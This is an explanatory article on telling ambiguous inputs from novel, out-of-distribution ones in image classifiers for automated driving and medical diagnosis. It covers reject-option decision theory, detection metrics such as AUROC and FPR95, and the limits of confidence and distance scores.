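# Telling Ambiguous Inputs from Novel Ones in Automated Driving and Medical Diagnosis

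## Ambiguous inputs, novel inputs and the errors between them

An image classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a picture. Automated vehicles use classifiers to recognise pedestrians and other traffic, and doctors use them to look for disease in scans and photographs. A classifier returns a label for every picture it receives, even when no label can be trusted. Engineers therefore often add a detector, a second program that flags such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can take over. An input may need flagging because it is ambiguous, meaning it is of a familiar kind but fits several labels, or because it is novel, meaning it is unlike anything in the data the classifier learned from. Many detectors confuse the two, although they call for different responses.

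Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, illustrate the difference with an imagined system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. One patient's image shows an implant. The image is novel because few training images contained one, and the classifier might mistake the implant for a sign of cancer. A human expert would not, so the system should send the image to an expert to label, and engineers can then add the labelled image to the training data. Another patient's image is of a familiar kind but is ambiguous because it holds too little information to show whether there is a cancer. The system can still give a reliable probability, which helps the patient decide about further tests or treatment. A third input is not an ultrasound image at all. Weiss and colleagues class it as invalid because no label is true of it. Here the system should raise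 an alert and not give even a probability.

Similar cases occur on roads. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) lists a bear in the middle of a residential street, which is novel to a system whose training data included no bears. A person with a bicycle can be ambiguous. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that a common labelling rule makes anyone with at least one foot on the ground a pedestrian and anyone with both feet on the vehicle a rider, and that some photographs don't show the deciding foot. Breitenstein and colleagues also list a camera blinded by the setting sun, which may produce a frame with nothing in it to label. A vehicle can slow down for the bear without knowing what it is. For the person with the bicycle, it can allow for the likely movements of both a pedestrian and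 a rider until later frames show the foot. If the camera is blinded, the vehicle gets no information from it and has to rely on other sensors or stop.

### Familiar, novel, ambiguous and hard

An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if the training data represents its kind, and novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it comes from a source or class that the training data does not represent. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) formalize this in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, where they define a "corner case" as a new observation $x$ with label $y$ whose joint probability $P(x, y)$ under the training data is close to zero. Novelty therefore depends on the training set, and engineers can remove it by collecting more data. For example, fog is no longer novel to a system that has been trained on it. People's sense of what is unusual is a poor guide to novelty.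 Breitenstein and colleagues count a rush-hour traffic jam among their anomalies, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that some automated driving systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

Whether an input is ambiguous does not depend on the model. Weiss and colleagues call an input $x$ truly ambiguous if $P(c \mid x) > 0$ for more than one class $c$, where $P$ is the true distribution of labels for inputs like $x$. In practice the term covers inputs for which more than one label has appreciable probability, even for an ideal expert who sees the same data, although the literal definition would also include a scan with a one-in-a-billion chance of a second diagnosis. A biopsy may settle the diagnosis for an ambiguous scan, but it does so by adding data, so the scan on its own is still ambiguous.

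A hard input is a familiar one that a given model tends to get wrong, though many hard inputs are clear to people. For example, *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) found that birds in flight against a blue background were hard for ResNet18, a standard image network, because they resembled the airplanes in its training data. Hard inputs are dangerous in their own right, and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) warns that a detector that flags only novel inputs will miss them because they resemble the training data.

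A good classifier should place ambiguous inputs near its decision boundary, where its preferred label switches from one class to another, because two labels could reasonably apply to them. But not every input near the boundary is ambiguous. The boundary is specific to one model and shifts when engineers retrain it, so an input close to it may be a clear case that the model has learned badly, or an invalid one. When Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 handwritten digits, out of 10,000, on which an off-the-shelf classifier was least certain, they found only 18 that looked as if they might be ambiguous.

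### Two kinds of uncertainty

More training data could help with many of the other 282 digits, but more bicycle photographs would not reveal a foot that the camera missed. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more training data could reduce. They call it aleatoric if it comes from the data, in which case more examples of the same kind would not reduce it. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) give a test for each. Epistemic uncertainty at a point is high if the model has never seen that point, and falls once the point is in the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty is high if repeated labelling of the same point would produce different labels.

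The second test makes sense only for inputs that the data distribution covers. The probability of a label given an input is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)},$$

and if inputs like $x$ never occur, $p(x)$ is zero and the fraction has no value. There is no fact about how ambiguous a cactus is between "cat" and "dog". So a system has to establish that an input is familiar before its estimate of ambiguity means anything. Real inputs seldom have a probability of exactly zero, of course, which makes this a matter of degree in practice.

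The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can change with the measurements a model has. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) describes two classes that overlap when a model has one measurement of each case and separate when it has two. The second measurement lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the same number of training examples now has to cover a larger space, leaving more gaps.

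Terminology varies too. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that may decline to answer, uses "ambiguity rejection" both when classes truly overlap and when a model is too simple to draw the right boundary, such as a straight line where the true boundary is a curve. More data fixes neither problem, but a more flexible model fixes the second. By the definitions above, inputs that only the straight line gets wrong are hard but not ambiguous.

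### New classes and changed conditions

Novel inputs also come in two sorts. Some belong to a new class, which the literature calls semantic shift. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give the example of a model that has learned certain types of skin lesion and is then shown a different skin condition. The model cannot be correct because its labels do not include the right answer. Other novel inputs have labels the model has learned but appear under new conditions, such as a scan of a known disease from another hospital's machine or a familiar street under piles of snow. The literature calls this covariate shift.

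The classifier may well be right when a condition has changed, so flagging every image from the new scanner would discard correct answers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that users often want a model to cope with such changes, and that flagging them works against that aim.

Schmidt and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that in driving, new classes usually appear in one part of the image, while changed conditions affect all of it. The rule does not hold for the ultrasound implant, which occupies one part of the image but leaves both labels possible, because the patient still either has the cancer or does not. The same implant would be a new class for a program that had to name every object in the image.

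### How a classifier and a detector work

A neural-network classifier works in two stages. The earlier layers convert a picture into a list of numbers, its features, which serve as an internal representation. In a well-trained network, pictures of the same class have similar features. The last layer converts the features into one raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into label probabilities:

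$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A classifier's class probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the picture shows, so one trained only on cats and dogs might return 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog when a photograph contains one of each (Fakour and colleagues' example), and 0.15 for cat and 0.85 for dog when it shows a cactus.

A detector computes one number for each input and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to flag the input or accept it. The number may be a confidence score, such as the largest label probability, or feature density, which measures how common the input's features are in the training data. Engineers often set the threshold using familiar inputs held out of training, for instance so that the detector flags 5% of them. A stricter threshold catches more novel inputs but also raises more false alarms.

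Even when a detector's false alarm rate is fixed, its miss rate can vary widely with the kind of novel input. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a well-known detector called ODIN on a classifier of small everyday photographs, with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images as novel. ODIN missed 4.3% of the novel images in one collection and 50.9% in another, a set of house-number photographs.

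A single threshold on one number can sort inputs into only two groups, but the ultrasound clinic needs to distinguish at least three kinds. This mismatch can cause the following errors.

| Error | In the ultrasound clinic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input flagged as novel (a false alarm) | An inconclusive but ordinary scan goes to an expert as something unknown | The expert cannot settle it either, and the patient does not get a usable probability |
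| Novel input taken for ambiguous | The scan with the implant comes back as "55% cancer" | The patient weighs a number that has nothing behind it |
| Novel input accepted with confidence | The scan with the implant comes back as "97% cancer" | Nobody has a reason to check |

The last two are both missed novelties, since the system treats a novel input as a familiar one. An inconclusive score of 55% may at least prompt a second look.

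### Measuring a detector: AUROC and FPR95

Research on detectors relies mainly on two figures. To see how they work, suppose a hospital tests a detector on 1,000 familiar scans, 100 of them ambiguous, and on 100 novel scans. The novelty scores fall into three bands.

| Novelty score | Clear familiar scans | Ambiguous familiar scans | Novel scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Middle | 200 | 50 | 35 |
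| Low | 690 | 10 | 5 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen novel scan scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC here is 0.89, counting a pair in the same band as half a success.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the error rate on one group when the threshold handles 95% of the other group correctly. If the hospital flags only the high band, 950 of the 1,000 familiar scans pass, but so do 40 of the 100 novel ones, so FPR95 is 40%. If it flags the high and middle bands, it catches 95 of the 100 novel scans but wrongly flags 300 familiar ones, so FPR95 is 30%. Both calculations are correct, but the first treats familiar scans as the positive class, while the second treats novel scans as the positive class.

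Published papers use both versions of FPR95. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat novel inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is a rate of false alarms. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is a rate of missed novelties, as it still is in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that cite one another switch between the two versions without saying so. Readers therefore cannot interpret an FPR95 without knowing which group is treated as positive. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the groups and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

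Neither figure shows which familiar inputs cause the false alarms. With only the high band flagged, the invented detector has a false-alarm rate of only 5%, but 40 of its 50 false alarms are on ambiguous scans. The rate is therefore 40% for ambiguous scans and about 1% for clear ones. Similarly, the AUROC is 0.89 overall but drops to about 0.6 when novel scans are compared with ambiguous ones alone. Li and colleagues also measured about 0.6 on real photographs when confidence-based detectors had to separate novel images from familiar ones that fit several labels.

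Other experiments suggest the same, though they deal with misclassified images, which are hard and only sometimes ambiguous. Most of the detectors in *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) confused misclassified familiar images with novel ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) matched each novel photograph to the familiar test photograph with the most similar features. The network had correctly classified 76% of these familiar photographs, compared with 92% of all familiar test photographs.

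When a detector's false-alarm rate varies between kinds of input, its overall rate is also unstable. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) found that a single threshold set for 5% false alarms overall gave very different rates for different classes, so the overall rate changed whenever the mix of classes did. Likewise, if the invented detector were used in a referral clinic where 300 of every 1,000 familiar scans were ambiguous, its false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to nearly 13%, with no change to the detector or its threshold.

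## What decision theory says a system should do with each kind of input

Whether a clinic should accept a false-alarm rate of 5% or 13% depends on how much harm false alarms and missed novelties cause. The decision-theoretic approach is to calculate the average harm from each possible action for a given input and choose the action that causes the least. Researchers have known the answer for ambiguous inputs since 1970. Novel inputs are harder because nobody can say in advance what they will look like.

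### Chow's rule for ambiguous inputs

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of a classifier that may decline to answer to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described the best way to trade errors against rejections. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$, a fraction of that. If the largest label probability is $\max_y p(y \mid x)$, the preferred label is wrong with probability $1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$, which is also the average cost of giving it. Rejecting costs $c$ whatever the input. The system should therefore reject when

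$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x) > c.$$

With $c = 0.2$, for example, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that how far the probability exceeds 0.8 doesn't matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. With two labels and a $c$ of 0.5 or more, the system should never reject, because even a coin toss has an expected loss no greater than that of a rejection.

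Chow's rule also implies that, if all errors are equally bad, the confidence score should be the largest probability rather than the entropy, which measures how spread out all the probabilities are. For example, if one input has two labels at 0.5 each and another has one label at 0.7 and thirty more at 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.63 for the second. A detector based on entropy would therefore reject the second input before the first, but the chosen label has a 50% chance of being wrong for the first input and only a 30% chance for the second. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) reports a severe case of this mismatch in a program that sorts questions from Yahoo Answers by topic. A score closely related to entropy had an AUROC of 0.18 for telling the program's errors from its correct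 decisions, far worse than chance.

When some errors are worse than others, the system has to compare average losses directly. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 10, a needless biopsy has a loss of 1, and a scan shows cancer with probability 0.05. Calling the scan benign has an average loss of 0.5, and calling it cancer has an average loss of 0.95. Benign is the better label, but if a rejection has a loss of 0.2, the system should reject the scan, even though the probability that it is benign is 0.95.

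A hospital that finds it hard to assign a loss to rejecting a case could instead set the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted cases, or the smallest share of cases that the system must decide by itself. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks inputs by the expected loss of their best label and rejects those above a threshold. The approaches differ only in how the threshold is found.

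Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the rejection rate. If engineers lower the threshold on $1 - \max p$ from 0.20 to 0.19, the newly rejected inputs are those with a 19% to 20% chance of error, so engineers can count them to work out how many errors the change avoids. Adding up the errors from such narrow ranges gives the error rate at any threshold, without labelled examples. This works only if the probabilities are correct. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, reports a finding by Fumera and colleagues that when a system has to estimate its probabilities from data, a separate threshold for each class can do better than Chow's single threshold.

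### Distance rejection for novel inputs

Chow assumed that the system knows every class. Dalitz notes that ambiguity is then the only reason to reject an input. The assumption often fails in the software Dalitz was working on, which reads old printed documents. A fragment of a broken character belongs to no class, yet the class probabilities still sum to 1. Adding an "unknown" class does not solve the problem, because there is no training data to show what its members look like.

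Dubuisson and Masson (1993) dealt with this by adding "distance rejection" for inputs too far from the training data to belong to any known class. They called Chow's kind "ambiguity rejection". Hendrickx and colleagues call distance rejection "novelty rejection", and *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) still presents ambiguity and novelty rejection as the two main frameworks. Dalitz describes Dubuisson and Masson's distance criterion as the average distance from an input to its nearest training examples. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, describe it as the density of training data from all classes combined at that input. Either way, the system rejects an input if the training data around it is too sparse.

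Le Capitaine and Frélicot draw the result as a map of three classes. Chow's rule rejects inputs in the middle, where the classes meet, and assigns everything else to a class, including inputs in the empty regions far from all three. Dubuisson and Masson's rule rejects those distant inputs as well. The early systems with both kinds of rejection applied the distance test first, then applied Chow's rule to the inputs that passed. That order is right because ambiguity is meaningful only for familiar inputs. However, two separate tests give no guidance on an input that is slightly ambiguous and slightly unusual.

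### One rule for both

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived a rule that weighs both reasons together. They count three costly outcomes and give each a weight:

- The system accepts a familiar input and labels it wrongly, with weight $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$.
- The system rejects a familiar input, with weight $c_{\text{in}}$.
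- The system accepts a novel input, with weight $c_{\text{out}}$.

The weights sum to 1, so only their relative sizes matter. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be how common inputs like $x$ are among familiar inputs, and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ how common they are among novel ones. Accepting $x$ then adds this much to the average cost:

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\, p_{\text{in}}(x) \left(1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)\right) + c_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out}}(x).$$

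Rejecting $x$ adds $c_{\text{in}}\, p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Dividing both by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule, which is to reject when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\left(1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)\right) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

The first term on the left is the loss from a likely labelling error, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$ given that the input is familiar. The second term is the loss from accepting a novel input, and it grows with the density ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. If $x$ never occurs among familiar inputs, the ratio has no finite value and the system should always reject $x$.

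Both older kinds of rejection are special cases. If accepting a novel input costs nothing, $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero and the rule becomes

$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x) > \frac{c_{\text{in}}}{1 - c_{\text{in}}},$$

which is Chow's rule, because the right-hand side is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If labelling errors cost nothing, $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$ and the first term vanishes. The system then rejects whenever the density ratio exceeds $c_{\text{in}}/c_{\text{out}}$. That amounts to Dubuisson and Masson's density threshold if novel inputs are equally likely everywhere, since the ratio is then highest where familiar inputs are rarest.

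The table applies the rule to four invented inputs, using $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.4$, which leaves a weight of 0.5 for labelling errors. The system rejects any input that scores above 0.1.

| Input | Largest probability | Density ratio | Error term | Novelty term | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, familiar | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.004 | 0.254 | Reject |
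| Novel, confidently labelled | 0.99 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.800 | 0.805 | Reject |
| Clear, familiar | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.029 | Accept |
| A little uncertain, a little unusual | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.060 | 0.135 | Reject |

The last input would pass if the system compared each risk with 0.1 separately, but the combined rule rejects it because the two risks sum to more than 0.1.

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives the same linear combination from three different starting points. One assigns penalties to outcomes, and the other two limit how many familiar inputs the system may reject and how many novel ones it may accept. The paper also reports a test on synthetic data in which each detector had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. The error rate on accepted familiar inputs was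 15.7% with the density ratio alone and 13.3% with the best combination. A detector that used only the chance of a labelling error could not meet the requirement at any threshold.

Their cost-based version shows something that Narasimhan and colleagues' weights hide, namely the share of inputs that are novel, $\pi$. With a wrong label costing 1, the system should reject when

$$\left(1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)\right) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > \varepsilon_1,$$

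where $\varepsilon_1$ is the cost of rejecting a familiar input, $\varepsilon_2$ the cost of accepting a novel one and $\varepsilon_3$ the cost of rejecting a novel one. Dividing the weights in the table by 0.5 puts them in this form, with $\varepsilon_1 = 0.2$ and a multiplier of 0.8 on the density ratio. If half of all inputs are novel, a multiplier of 0.8 means that accepting a novel input costs 0.8 more than rejecting it, slightly less than a labelling error. If only 1% are novel, it means that accepting one costs about 79 times as much as a labelling error.

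In Narasimhan and colleagues' main experiments, half of each test set was novel. A developer who carried weights over from such a test to a clinic where 1% of scans are novel would make a missed novelty count 100 times as much, possibly without noticing. The density ratio is also easy to misread when novel inputs are rare. In that clinic, an input with a ratio of 2 has only a 2% chance of being novel, though a reader might take the ratio to mean that the input is probably novel.

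### Why a confidence threshold can fail badly

Many detectors skip the density ratio and reject any input whose largest label probability is too low. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that this can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions, even if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for familiar inputs.

Their proof uses a classifier trained on every class except one. Suppose the classes are conditions A, B and C, and C is left out of training. An all-knowing expert would give one scan probabilities of 0.60 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C, and a second scan 0.098, 0.002 and 0.90. The classifier has no label for C, so it divides the whole probability between A and B in the same ratio as the expert. It gives A a probability of 0.67 on the first scan and 0.98 on the second. A confidence threshold would therefore reject the first scan, which is probably A, before the second, which is probably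 C.

The reported number may also carry no information about C. If A and B are equally likely, the classifier reports 50% for each, whether the chance of C is 1% or 99%, so no threshold on the largest probability can tell the two situations apart. This worst-case result proves that such problems exist but doesn't establish how often they arise in practice.

Using the density ratio would avoid the failure, but a developer seldom knows $p_{\text{out}}$. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that without assumptions about the data, no method is guaranteed to get close to the best rule from familiar examples alone, however many there are. For example, a developer with the same set of ordinary mole photographs might later face pictures of tattoos or of a rare cancer that looks almost like a mole, and the two call for different rules. A density threshold would probably catch the tattoos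 but would miss many of the cancers, because they fall where familiar examples are common.

Developers therefore must guess the ratio or estimate it from other data, such as unlabelled inputs recorded during use. The rule's performance depends heavily on how good the estimate is. Narasimhan and colleagues put two existing novelty scores into the combined rule and compared each version with a plain confidence threshold, measuring the average loss across all rejection rates. On a classifier that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, one of the scores beat the threshold in every comparison. On a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the same score did worse than the threshold on all eight collections of novel images, while the other score did better on five and worse on three. A simpler rule can therefore beat the combined rule, which is the best possible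 only when its inputs are right.

### When the reason for rejection matters

The combined rule adds the two risks into one number and leads to a single action. This is enough if every rejected case goes to the same radiologist, who will look at the scan either way and lose a little time at most if it is wrongly labeled "ambiguous" instead of "novel." The reason for rejection matters once the system can respond to rejected cases in more than one way.

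*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that can answer, pass the case to an expert or decline to answer. It splits the expected loss from answering into a reducible part, which the expert could remove, and an irreducible part, which remains even if the expert knows the true probability of every label. The expected loss is the sum of both parts if the system answers, the irreducible part plus a fee if it asks the expert, and a fixed penalty if it declines.

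Suppose the fee for consulting the expert is 0.1 and the penalty for declining is 0.4. A case with a reducible loss of 0.30 and an irreducible loss of 0.05 has a total loss of 0.35 if the system answers and 0.15 if the expert does, so the system should pass it on. A case with a reducible loss of 0.02 and an irreducible loss of 0.50 has a total loss of 0.52 if the system answers and 0.60 if the expert does. Both exceed the penalty, so the system should decline. A system that ranked cases only by total uncertainty would send the second case to the expert first.

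On synthetic data, separating the two parts of the loss clearly helped. The gain mostly disappeared on three real collections, one of small photographs and two of sentence pairs, because cases with a high irreducible loss tended to have a high total loss too. Peale and colleagues found that most of the remaining advantage came from correcting models whose probabilities were wrong. On one of the sentence collections, the three-action system still performed better than either version restricted to two. All three collections measure disagreement between human labellers, so these results apply more to familiar inputs than to novel ones.

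For novel inputs, responses can differ much more in cost. Suppose the ultrasound clinic has an ambiguity route, which gives the patient a probability and books a further test, and a novelty route, which sends the scan to a senior specialist. The costs in this table are invented, but a clinic could draw up its own, and dermatology researchers have published a cost matrix for real diagnoses.

| Action | Cost if the scan is familiar | Cost if the scan is novel |
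|---|---|---|
| Accept the label | 30 if the label is wrong, 0 if it is right | 100 |
| Ambiguity route | 3 | 40 |
| Novelty route | 8 | 5 |

The ambiguity route has a loss of 3 for a familiar scan but 40 for a novel one, because the patient receives a meaningless probability and waits for a test that may not help. The novelty route has a loss of 8 for a familiar scan, because it takes a specialist's time, and 5 for a novel one. If $q$ is the probability that a scan is novel, the expected loss is $3(1 - q) + 40q$ for the ambiguity route and $8(1 - q) + 5q$ for the novelty route. The two are equal at $q = 0.125$, so the novelty route is better when the chance of novelty is above one in eight. The threshold is this low because choosing the wrong route adds 35 to the loss for a novel scan but only 5 for a familiar one.

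If the scan is certainly familiar, the clinic should follow Chow's rule and accept any label that is more than 90% likely. But even if the label would be certain for a familiar scan, the clinic should stop accepting it once the chance of novelty reaches about 5%. Between 5% and 12.5%, the clinic should treat the scan as ambiguous, which gives it a cheap second look.

The rarer novel scans are, the more unusual a scan must be before the system sends it down the novelty route. If 1% of scans are novel, the chance that a scan is novel reaches one in eight when scans like it are about 14 times as common among novel scans as among familiar ones. If 10% are novel, a ratio of 1.3 is enough.

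When a system rejects an input because of poor image quality, the easiest remedy may be to take another photograph. Erlygin and colleagues study systems that match a face or a voice against a list of known people. A badly blurred photograph of someone on the list may resemble nobody on it, so the system wrongly rejects a familiar person as a stranger with a probability close to 1. That probability doesn't reveal the mistake. Erlygin and colleagues add a penalty for rejections that rest on poor image quality and don't point to any particular stranger. Across their image and audio tests, the resulting score was the best or tied for the best at identifying the system's wrong decisions.

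### Counting the alarms

Separating ambiguity from novelty also changes how many alarms people must handle. Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 scans, of which 100 are novel, 1,000 are ambiguous and 8,900 are clear. A detector meant to find novel scans flags 80% of the novel ones, 70% of the ambiguous ones and 2% of the clear ones.

| | Novel scans flagged | Ambiguous scans flagged | Clear scans flagged | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are novel |
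|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 80 | 700 | 178 | 958 | 8% |
| Flags only 5% of ambiguous scans | 80 | 50 | 178 | 308 | 26% |

The specialist finds one novel scan in every twelve alarms from the original detector and about one in every four from the improved one. Both detectors miss the same 20 novel scans. The improved detector does better only because it raises fewer false alarms on ambiguous scans, which make up a tenth of the clinic's scans and four fifths of the original detector's false alarms.

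The clinic could also cut false alarms by raising the threshold on the original detector. Suppose this reduces false alarms from 878 to 200 but increases missed novel scans from 20 to 50. The lower threshold then catches 30 more novel scans but raises 678 more false alarms, or about 23 for each extra scan caught. The lower threshold is better only if missing a novel scan is worse than about 23 false alarms.

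By the invented figures above, lowering the threshold isn't worthwhile. A false alarm adds a loss of at least 5, the difference between the two routes for a familiar scan. A miss adds at most 95, the difference between accepting a novel scan and sending it to the specialist. A miss is therefore at most 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The improved detector is a much better option, since it catches the same 30 extra scans as the lower threshold with only 28 more false alarms than the higher one.

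All of these figures depend on how rare novel scans are. If only 10 of the 10,000 scans were novel and the number of false alarms stayed about the same, the original detector would catch 8 of them, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be for novel scans. The lower threshold would catch only 3 more novel scans than the higher one, with about 226 extra false alarms for each.

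## Why common detection scores confuse ambiguity with novelty

The original detector in the last example raised most of its false alarms on ambiguous scans. Real detectors are prone to the same error because most compute their scores from a network trained only to tell familiar classes apart. Li and colleagues argue that such scores measure the wrong thing. Confidence scores measure doubt about which known label applies, and distance scores measure how unusual an input's features are. Either the doubt or the unusualness can be high for a familiar input and low for a novel one.

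### Confidence scores

The simplest confidence score is the largest softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, and the detector flags an input when it is low. Another is the entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

which is 0 bits when one label has all the probability and 1 bit when two labels have half each. Here the detector flags high values. Both scores depend only on the label probabilities, so neither can tell an ambiguous input from a novel one that receives the same probabilities.

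ImageNet gives each photograph one official label, although many show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues used later human annotations to find these multi-label photographs. The photographs are familiar because they come from the same collection as the training data, and ambiguous because an annotator could have recorded any of several labels. The networks were much less certain about them than about other familiar photographs. The AUROC of about 0.6 mentioned earlier came from separating the multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes.

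The opposite error, accepting novel images as familiar, was also common. Networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which match no ImageNet class, as about familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and three collections of novel images, when the threshold on the largest probability was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 66.5% of novel ones. Softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores, since adding 5 to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two other detection scores keep this information by using the raw scores directly, but they still accepted more than 60% of novel images, as did entropy.

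Li and colleagues found high miss rates in language too, using a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same 95% setting, the detectors accepted at least 95% of the sentence pairs in the SNLI dataset and 83% to 88% of those in the QNLI dataset. The SNLI result is weak evidence of failure, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data and the model may well label its pairs correctly. QNLI is a better test because it comes from a question-answering task.

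Confidence scores do better at catching misclassified images. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many scores on two network designs in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, simple scores based on label probabilities were the best at this task on both.

### Distance scores

The most common distance score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let $h(x)$ be the features of input $x$, $\mu_c$ the average features of class $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how features vary around their class averages. The squared distance to the nearest class is

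$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each difference by the usual spread in that direction. If features vary independently, a difference of 2 adds 1 to the distance where the variance is 4, but adds 16 where the variance is 0.25. The score therefore measures how far an input's features are from those of any known class, allowing for normal variation.

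A detector that measures an input's distance from the class averages can also mistake ambiguous inputs for novel ones. Suppose a network has one feature, normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, and the class averages are 0 and 6. An input with equal evidence for both classes may have a feature value of 3, which gives a squared distance of 9 from each average. About 95% of inputs in either class have a squared distance below 3.84 from their own average, so a detector with a threshold of 3.84 would flag the ambiguous input. It would accept a novel input with a feature value of 0.5.

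A network can give novel inputs the same features as familiar ones. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it learned to label with 95% accuracy on test images. They then tested it on photographs of dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Confidence scores have the same problem, because the network computes its label probabilities from the same features. Some newer methods regularise the network so that different inputs keep different features.

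Even when the features contain the needed information, a detector may not use it. Li and colleagues used examples of novel images to pick the most useful directions in the feature space, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and photographs of plants and animals, so a developer who doesn't know what novel inputs will look like can't know which directions to keep.

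Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same problem while auditing a different kind of detector. In 19 tests on images, text and documents, a classifier trained on both familiar and novel inputs separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. The size of the gap varied widely. For office memos, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937 and the classifier 0.985, but for one class of newsgroup posts, the detectors reached only 0.51 to 0.60 and the classifier 0.882.

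Balachandran also found that a faulty test can make a detector look much worse than it is. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on the memos, far below chance, because the supposedly novel memos were in its training data. When the model was retrained without them, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The dog experiment does not have this flaw, since the network never trained on dogs.

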